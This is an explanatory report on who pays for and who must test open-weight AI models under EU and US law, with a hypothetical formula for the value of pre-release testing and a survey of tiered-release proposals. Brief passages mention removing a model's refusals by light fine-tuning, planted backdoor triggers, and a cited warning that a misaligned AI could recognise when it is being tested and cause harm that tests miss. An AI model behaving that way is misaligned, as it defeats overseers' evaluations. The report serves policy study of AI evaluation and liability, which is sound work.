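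A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and evaluate the model's systemic risks, because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect those risks.

Few modifiers will have to do this. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold, and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

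The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is, though. Training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training data. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, a company modifying it would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to cross the threshold. Fine-tuning on 100 examples, which can be enough to weaken a model's safeguards, might take 50,000 tokens, or one hundred-millionth of that additional training. The European Commission calls its test indicative and may revise it, but for now a company could remove a model's refusals without taking on any of the developer's duties.

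A seller can also become responsible for a model it never changed. If a developer clearly excludes use of its model in the EU, and a company gets the model elsewhere and sells a product containing it in the EU, the Commission considers that company the model's provider.

### What the seller must test

The AI Act has separate rules for finished products. It calls the seller the "provider" of the AI system and the hospital that uses it the "deployer". If the system is high-risk, Article 9 requires the provider to test it before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The colonoscopy tool would probably be high-risk, because medical software that guides treatment usually needs approval from an independent body.

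These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Meanwhile, the colonoscopy tool must still meet the existing rules for medical devices.

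For many high-risk products, the Act requires the seller to test the product but lets the seller decide whether to pay for external evaluation. An independent body would assess the colonoscopy tool, but a company selling recruitment software can usually assess its own product.

The seller will also need information from the developer, such as the model's known failures. Under the amended Article 25, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the seller on the information, technical access and help it will provide. Free open-source tools and components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Breaking this rule can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

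It is hard to see how this will work for a model that anyone can download without contacting the developer. A licence might count as a written agreement, but most open licences don't commit the developer to providing any help.

### Who compensates the patient in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. Member states must let people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, whether installed or used online, and the directive treats makers of AI systems as manufacturers.

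The patient could claim against the seller, even if the defect was already in the weights the developer published. The European Union's directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But according to one of its recitals, a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, while the software's original maker cannot. The seller could not then recover the compensation from the developer under the directive.

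A university that publishes weights for research would probably be exempt. The exemption is less certain for a company like Moonshot, which sells access to the same model it gives away, because under the directive supplying something free of charge can still be commercial. If a court found the release commercial, the patient might be able to claim against both the developer and the seller.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as a manufacturer, and so may be liable too. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. This test does not depend on how much computing the modification used, so a small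 amount of fine-tuning could be enough. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it did not affect, but that may be difficult when fine-tuning has changed weights throughout the network.

The directive also gives the seller reasons to test and keep records. The patient normally has to prove that the tool was defective and caused the harm, but the court must presume a defect if the seller fails to disclose relevant evidence or has breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. It must also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. Good test results improve the seller's chance of rebutting these presumptions.

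To defend itself, a seller has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, so it isn't enough to say that it didn't look. Open weights may make it harder to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, because the seller could have retrained the model or examined its internals. The seller also can't use a contract or licence to exclude its liability to the patient.

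The patient could still lose the case. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) warns that causation can be hard to establish when software only prompts a person to make a harmful decision. Here, a doctor accepted the tool's recommendation and could have checked the report.

A hospital that builds its own tool might also be liable. The directive does not cover services such as medical treatment, but in *Veedfald* (2001) the EU's Court of Justice considered a defective liquid that one hospital had made and another had used in treatment. The European Law Institute suggests that the same reasoning could make an organisation liable as the manufacturer of software it developed for its own services. The court has not yet decided whether this reasoning applies when the software and the service are closely intertwined.

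### What manufacturers must check under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, including most software. Medical devices have their own rules. Under the Act, the manufacturer of an assistant that reads a company's emails, for example, must assess the security risks of the assistant's intended and foreseeable uses. It must also handle vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the assistant, normally at least five years.

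The manufacturer must also exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free software that was not supplied commercially. For a downloaded model, this would presumably mean checking how easily attackers can hijack it and searching for planted triggers, though the law does not list particular tests. The model's original developer often has no such duties. The law firm Lewis Silkin says the Act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

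A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever maintains the component, deal with the vulnerability and share any fix it develops. This could reduce the secrecy around product assessments, because at least the model's developer would learn of the flaw. The manufacturer must also give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product.

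According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most others start on 11 December 2027. But these rules concern only security, so an assistant could comply with them and still give customers bad medical advice.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no equivalent set of national rules. A developer can use its licence to limit what it owes the companies that download its model. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides software "as is" and disclaims most liability. These terms make it hard for a seller to recover its losses from the developer, but they don't bind a patient who never agreed to them.

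An injured patient can sue a company for negligence, but must show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Testing is good evidence of care, while ignoring a published warning about a model would weaken the company's defense. The patient may also be able to sue under product liability law, which varies by state. The European Law Institute notes that most states have strict liability for defective products, and that courts no longer rule out treating software as a product.

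Current lawsuits may clarify the law. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a boy who killed himself claim that ChatGPT coached him to do it. In another case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harmful platform design. But these companies ran their own services, so the cases do not establish what a developer owes people harmed by a product that another company built on the developer's open weights. Companies have also settled many similar lawsuits, which prevents higher courts from deciding the question.

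Industry-specific rules give some sellers a clearer duty to test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds the manufacturer of a medical device responsible for the device's safety, even if the device contains off-the-shelf software, although the FDA's rules don't cover some tools that only advise doctors. Similarly, federal regulators hold a bank responsible for work it outsources, so a bank that uses an open-weight model to assess loans can't shift responsibility to the model's developer if the results break lending law.

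### Whether insurers and buyers make companies test

The threat of a lawsuit has less effect on companies with little money. If a serious injury would cost the seller $2 million in compensation, a $40,000 assessment pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a claim by two percentage points. But a start-up with only $200,000 can't lose more than that, so the assessment would have to lower the chance by 20 points to be worth buying.

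Insurance could solve this problem or make it worse. If an insurer covers the whole claim and charges every company the same premium, the seller has little financial reason to test. If the insurer charges less for tested products or refuses to cover untested ones, even a small company has a reason to pay for testing. An insurer could also exclude AI from its policies, which would give larger companies more reason to be careful but might leave the victims of a bankrupt start-up with nothing.

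Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow the exclusions that insurers have requested. They also want public buyers to require frontier AI companies to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, so that it is clear whether the companies are covered.

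These are proposals, and there is little public evidence that insurers or government buyers already require outside tests of products built on open-weight models.

Certification could let many companies share the cost of checking one model. *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) allows the European Commission to set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or other parties assess whether open-source software meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. If such a programme covered an open-weight model, manufacturers could rely on its assessment for part of their due diligence.

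A certificate is only as reliable as the testing behind it, and a company that pays for one may look for a lenient tester. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work.

### Regulating modifiers or the original developer

Liability mostly takes effect after someone has been harmed, so lawmakers may also want to set rules in advance for those who modify models. Williams and colleagues consider three options: regulating the companies and individuals who modify models, making the original developers reduce the risks of modification, and relying on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law.

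The best reason to regulate modifiers directly is that they control how the model is changed. A company that trains a model on virology papers knows what it has done and can test for new dangerous abilities. Regulators could require these tests, along with reports of serious incidents. But modifiers range from individuals to large corporations all over the world, so a rule covering all of them would be hard to enforce and would burden many people who pose almost no risk.

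There are far fewer original developers than developers who build on their models, and the original developers usually have more money and know more about the model. A regulator could require them to add safeguards or restrict modifications. But Williams and colleagues warn that this might make them too restrictive, and could leave the regulator unable to act directly when those measures fail.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer refuse fine-tuning requests or check the data people use for fine-tuning, which makes regulation through the original developer harder. Regulating an open-weight developer to reduce the risks of modification therefore largely means regulating what it does before release.

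Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and rules for original developers, then adding targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This seems sensible, but those duties should not depend only on how much computing power a modifier uses. A company that sells a version of a frontier model with its refusals removed may need to do more testing than one that uses far more computing power to teach a model Icelandic.

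The EU already divides responsibility in this way for one kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned companies from supplying AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies if a system foreseeably produces such images without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. People who use an AI system to make these images also break the law. If a user has to retrain a model to make them, responsibility falls mainly on that user, if the authorities can find them.

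### Harms that nobody pays for

Even in the EU, many victims would have no one to claim from under the Product Liability Directive.

| Harm | Who might pay under the directive | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A medical tool injures a patient | The seller, and perhaps the modifier or developer | Proving that the tool caused the injury |
| An investment tool loses a customer's savings | Nobody | The directive does not cover purely financial losses |
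| An AI agent deletes a company's records | Nobody | The directive protects people, not companies |
| A product injures someone after its seller has gone bankrupt | Another liable company, if there is one | Compensation schemes are optional for member states |
| A criminal uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital | Usually nobody | The criminal is not selling a product and may be impossible to identify |

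Some of these victims have other options. The company whose records disappeared could sue the seller under their contract, and the investor might have a claim under national law. Victims of the hospital attack rarely have a realistic claim against anyone.

If the attacker had hijacked a hospital's own AI product and injured a patient, the patient might have a claim against the seller. Someone else's contribution to the harm does not reduce the seller's liability for a defective product. But if the attacker ran the model privately, there would be no seller to claim against. The directive does not apply to the developer's release if it was non-commercial. If it was commercial, the patient would still have to show that the model was defective, even though the attacker may have removed its safeguards and trained it for the attack.

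An American negligence claim would face similar problems, because courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime. Skipping worst-case testing might make a developer more likely to be found liable, but the victims would first need to find out which model the attacker had used.

Deployers therefore have little financial reason to test for this kind of harm. Someone else has to pay for that testing, most plausibly the developer or a government.

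## How could the amount of evaluation before release be set?

Whoever requires or pays for testing before release has to decide how much is enough. EU law has a general principle for such decisions, proportionality, which limits the burdens public authorities can impose in pursuit of their aims. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) explains how it could apply to AI models. Its two lead authors work at the EU's AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

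### The proportionality test

Under this principle, an evaluation that a regulator requires must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

A suitable evaluation provides enough useful information about a given risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful differences in ability, measure skills that matter for that risk, and follow sound measurement practice. For example, a hacking test that every new model passes is of little use because it can't detect further improvement. The evaluation must also reflect how people will access the model. For an open-weight model, this presumably means worst-case testing.

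An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome one would work at least as well. If a $50,000 test reveals as much about a model's knowledge of viruses as a $500,000 test, a regulator can't require the more expensive one. Burden also includes staff time, disruption to the business and access to sensitive parts of the model. Comparing tests is often harder than this, because one may be more realistic and another more reliable.

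Even the cheapest way to get a piece of information may cost more than the information is worth. The regulator judges whether an evaluation is balanced by weighing what it would reveal against its burden, considering how risky the model seems and how much the developer can afford.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and moving to demanding ones only when there is a reason. A model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to manage the real one, so evaluators may be able to stop there. If the model does well, or the result is unclear, they can give it more realistic tasks, more time and more tools until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Mougan and colleagues think that the precautionary principle in EU law gives this confidence considerable weight against the cost of further testing.

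Their example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after being shown the relevant code | Low |
| BountyBench | Do a wider range of tasks under conditions closer to those of human experts | Higher, because testers must set up several systems |
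| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws from start to finish | Apparently the highest |

All three tests can count as necessary, because each can provide a level of information that neither of the others could provide with less burden. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, and BountyBench or CyberGym only if there were signs of higher risk. Success on HonestCyberEval is only weak evidence of danger, because a real attacker wouldn't know where the flaws were.

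A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if the model attempted the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about zero on biological threats only because it refused to answer, so a regulator that began with a quick test of the released model could have stopped evaluating it too early. Even the quickest test of an open-weight model should therefore use a version that doesn't refuse.

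Mougan and colleagues list open-source availability among the early indicators of risk that a regulator could use before it has any test results. A regulator might therefore start with a more demanding test for an open-weight model than for a similar closed one. They also say that the burden on a developer depends partly on how it plans to release the model and on whether its constraints are self-inflicted, though they don't give examples. For example, a developer that has promised to publish its weights in two weeks would have weak grounds to object to a test that takes four, but a university that earns nothing from its model might have good grounds to object to the price. Outsiders' ability to inspect the weights is not a reason for less testing under either consideration.

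### A formula for the value of testing

Mougan and colleagues leave the final balance to judgement. A simple formula can show how scrutiny after release affects that balance. It is only an illustration, which comes from none of the works discussed here, and its numbers are hypothetical:

V = p · s · H · (1 − q · r) − C

- V is the value of testing before release.
- p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw.
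- s is the chance that the test finds the flaw.
- H is the harm the flaw causes if nobody ever finds it.
- q is the chance that scrutiny after release finds the flaw.
- r is the share of the harm that people can still avoid at that point.
- C is the cost of the test.

The formula assumes that a flaw found before release causes no harm, and that the test's chance of finding a flaw is independent of the chance that later scrutiny finds it.

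Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm, and a $1 million test would find the flaw 60% of the time. If nobody examined the model after release, the test would prevent $3 million of harm on average (0.05 × 0.6 × $100 million). But if the model is closed, scrutiny after release might find the flaw 30% of the time and allow the developer to avoid 90% of the harm, which would prevent 27% of the harm on average even without the test. The test's added benefit is therefore the remaining 73% of the $3 million, or $2.19 million, which is $1.19 million more than the test costs.

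| Model | q | r | Harm prevented by the test | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.3 | 0.9 | $2.19 million | $1.19 million |
| Open, with a repairable flaw | 0.7 | 0.6 | $1.74 million | $0.74 million |
| Open, with an irreparable flaw | 0.7 | 0.05 | $2.90 million | $1.90 million |

In this example, publishing the weights more than doubles the chance that someone finds the flaw after release. This makes testing before release less valuable than for the closed model if the flaw can be repaired, and more valuable if it can't be, because outsiders can find such a flaw but do little about it.

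Whether openness reduces the value of earlier testing depends on the product of q and r. With these numbers, it does so only if people can still avoid more than about 39% of the harm when outsiders find the flaw. If they can avoid less than 27%, testing is worth more for the open model even if outsiders are certain to find the flaw.

Testing for the repairable flaw would still be worth $200,000 more than it cost even if outsiders were certain to find the flaw, because 40% of the harm would happen before they could prevent it.

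A single answer for the whole model would be too crude, because the same model can have both kinds of flaw. For example, it might often make up facts and also be able to explain how to make a virus more dangerous.

### What the formula leaves out

The chance of finding a flaw depends on how much testing evaluators do. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a method in which testers send a model the same prompt many times, rather than the one or three times typical of benchmarks. Testers can choose the number of repeats based on how precisely they want to estimate the failure rate.

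Suppose another $700,000 of testing would raise the chance of finding the flaw from 60% to 80%. This would prevent another $965,000 of harm from the irreparable flaw, $730,000 from the flaw in the closed model and $580,000 from the repairable flaw. The extra testing would be worth its cost for the irreparable flaw, barely worth it for the closed model, and not worth it for the repairable flaw.

But more testing doesn't always help. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns against trusting results that hold in a simple mathematical model but not in reality. For example, such a model might imply that enough tests can make the harm from a misaligned AI arbitrarily small, which is false if the AI can cause harm in ways the tests don't detect, or can tell when it is no longer being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some failures appear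 only in real use, and that testing before release can't anticipate all of them.

Estimating s is therefore difficult, but evaluators can at least work out what a test could detect before they run it, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends. For example, they can calculate how rare a failure could be and still be likely to show up in the number of conversations they plan to run. The paper compares current AI testing to early drug trials, when regulators took the absence of side effects in a small trial as evidence of safety.

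The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because evaluators before and after release often use similar methods and so may find the same flaws and miss the same ones. If outsiders would have found everything the early test finds, the value of testing for the repairable flaw falls from $740,000 to $200,000, while the value of testing for the irreparable flaw hardly changes. Early evaluators can add more by looking for problems that outsiders are likely to miss, such as what the model can do after expensive retraining.

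Developers don't always act on bad results either. If a developer ignored half the flaws that evaluators found, the test would lose about $130,000 on the repairable flaw and gain only about $450,000 on the irreparable one. Rules about what a developer must do after a bad result can therefore matter as much as the tests.

The formula also omits the benefits of releasing a model. A false alarm could delay a useful model for months, which would matter more if many hospitals and researchers were waiting for it. If other public models already share a flaw, H should include only the harm that the new release adds.

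A 5% chance of $100 million in harm and a 0.05% chance of $10 billion both have an expected harm of $5 million, although many people would pay more to prevent the larger disaster. Nobody knows the true values of these probabilities, so a regulator would have to try a range of them.

Finally, the formula includes everyone's losses, while a developer may count only its own. A developer that expected to pay for a tenth of the harm would save at most $290,000 by spending $1 million on the test. It would rationally skip the test, even though the test was worth its cost to society.

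### Lower thresholds for open-weight models

Several organisations have proposed rules for how much testing to require. None of the rules uses this formula, but each makes more sense for some values of q and r than for others.

| Rule | Effect of publishing the weights | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Lower thresholds | Precautions begin at a lower level of ability | People can avoid little harm after release |
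| Tiered release | Weights come last, or never | Outsiders can find flaws while access is still limited |
| Equal testing | None on the duty to test | Nobody knows q and r well enough to set different duties |
| Exemption | No required testing | Outsiders find most flaws and people can still avoid most of the harm |

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework that sets lower thresholds for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues base its thresholds on a model's abilities, where people will use it, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Under this framework, a model is too risky to publish when the first three together create more danger than society can absorb. The same model might therefore become safe to publish later, once software companies have fixed more flaws or DNA suppliers screen their orders better.

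The result of this assessment puts a model in one of three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that someone has modified for harm. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary precautions.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer can release the model in stages, restrict it to approved users, or offer it through an API while it evaluates whether to publish the weights.
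- Red: the risk is unacceptable, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

A closed model in the yellow zone could go on sale with identity checks, filters and monitoring. These measures don't work on downloaded copies, so the framework uses restricted or staged release for open-weight models instead. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access and opened the API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

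Tse and colleagues also base the amount of scrutiny on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards. One that matches them needs standardised evaluations, and one well below them needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry and the open-weight community.

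This comparison keeps costs low for small developers, but under it, an open-weight model of a given ability needs less scrutiny as closed models improve and it falls further behind them, even though it would help an attacker just as much as before. The zones can correct for this because they depend on limits that don't change as closed models improve. However, Tse and colleagues don't specify how far behind "well below" is, or how much lower the thresholds for open-weight models should be, so two developers could apply the framework to the same model and reach different conclusions.

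The framework assumes that r is low because corrections may never reach downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues expect open weights to raise q, but warn that this depends on whether outsiders have the skills and coordination to act on what they find. They say thresholds could rise if the community becomes good at spotting threats. That would be reasonable if the community also became better at preventing the harm.

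### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 paper by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that the safer a developer has shown a model to be, the more open access to it should be. Most models could still be fully open. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but would be useful to science, the developer could let only verified researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them a copy.

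They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They also warn against a system that scrutinizes closed models rigorously but equally capable open-weight models very little.

Their proposal leaves the thresholds to AI safety institutes and experts in fields such as chemical weapons. In a shorter statement, the Centre for Future Generations says evaluators should decide whether a model is safe to release "under current conditions", and what further safeguards it would need if not. The comparison with medical data also has limits, because a verified researcher who leaks the weights gives everyone a working model that the developer can't get back.

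Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, describes how an AI developer might put tiers into practice. The company would widen access only when the evidence supported it:

- Defenders get early access through an API, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
- Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model to build tools that detect attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers get white-box access to study how the model fails.
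- The public gets monitored access, which can reveal patterns of misuse before the controls come off.

These stages don't have to end with an open release. Thinking Machines offers fine-tuning through its own service, Tinker, where it can monitor users and revoke their access. This provides much of the benefit of open weights with less risk, although a user who can fine-tune a model can misuse it in more ways than one who can only send it prompts.

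The company had already published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, covering general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and loss of control. The company also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models gave, and concluded that publishing the two models was unlikely to add material risk. Neither model was at the frontier, so the decision was easier than it would be for the developer of a stronger model.

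Staged release could combine some of the advantages of open and closed models, because more outsiders can examine the model while the developer can still withdraw it. In the earlier example, an untested open model with an irreparable flaw causes an average of $4.8 million in harm. Suppose outsiders with limited access found half of such flaws before the developer published the weights, and the developer could then avoid 90% of the harm from those flaws. The average would fall to $2.75 million, even if nobody found any more flaws later.

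But this works only if the developer is willing to stop. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, or what would make it pause. Without such rules, staged release could turn into a fixed schedule that ends with publication whatever the outsiders find.

### Equal testing and exemption

In July 2026, Anthropic called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic made the proposal while denying accusations that it wanted to ban open-weight models to protect its business.

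Anthropic thinks open-weight models may be riskier, but wants tests to determine whether a particular model is. It gives biology as an example where attackers may have a large advantage, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years. In that case, r would be close to zero. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from stricter rules on free competitors, but its argument about vaccines doesn't depend on that.

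In the example above, testing was worth its cost for both kinds of open model and for the closed one, which supports an equal duty to test all three. That doesn't mean they all need the same tests. If evaluators tested every model with its safeguards on, they would miss what attackers could do with the open ones. If they instead tested what a realistic attacker could do with each model, open-weight models would need more work, even under the same rule.

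Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June proposal covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. But Anthropic says that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, takes much less computing power than training from scratch. A distilled model could therefore be dangerous and still fall below the computing threshold. Even an inexpensive test of ability would be a better way to decide which models need more testing.

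Dahlkamp and colleagues reported that the White House planned to leave open models out of its voluntary review. According to Xinhua, some could still face review later if their abilities improved sharply. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter whose signatories include Google, Meta and OpenAI, makes the best argument for such an exemption. It argues that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities, which in effect means that q and r are both high. The letter opposes bans and "premature restrictions" but supports rigorous evaluation, so its signatories could accept testing before release.

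In the example, an exemption would make sense only if outsiders prevented more than two-thirds of the harm. If they found 80% of flaws, people would still need to avoid more than 83% of the harm from each one. This may be realistic for some software bugs, but the letter acknowledges that modified versions of a model are difficult to trace or reverse. It also favours "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would mean waiting until some of the harm had happened.

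A better reason to exempt a model is that it can't do much damage. If the worst flaw in the example could cause only $10 million of harm, a $1 million test would cost more than it saved, whether the model was open or closed.
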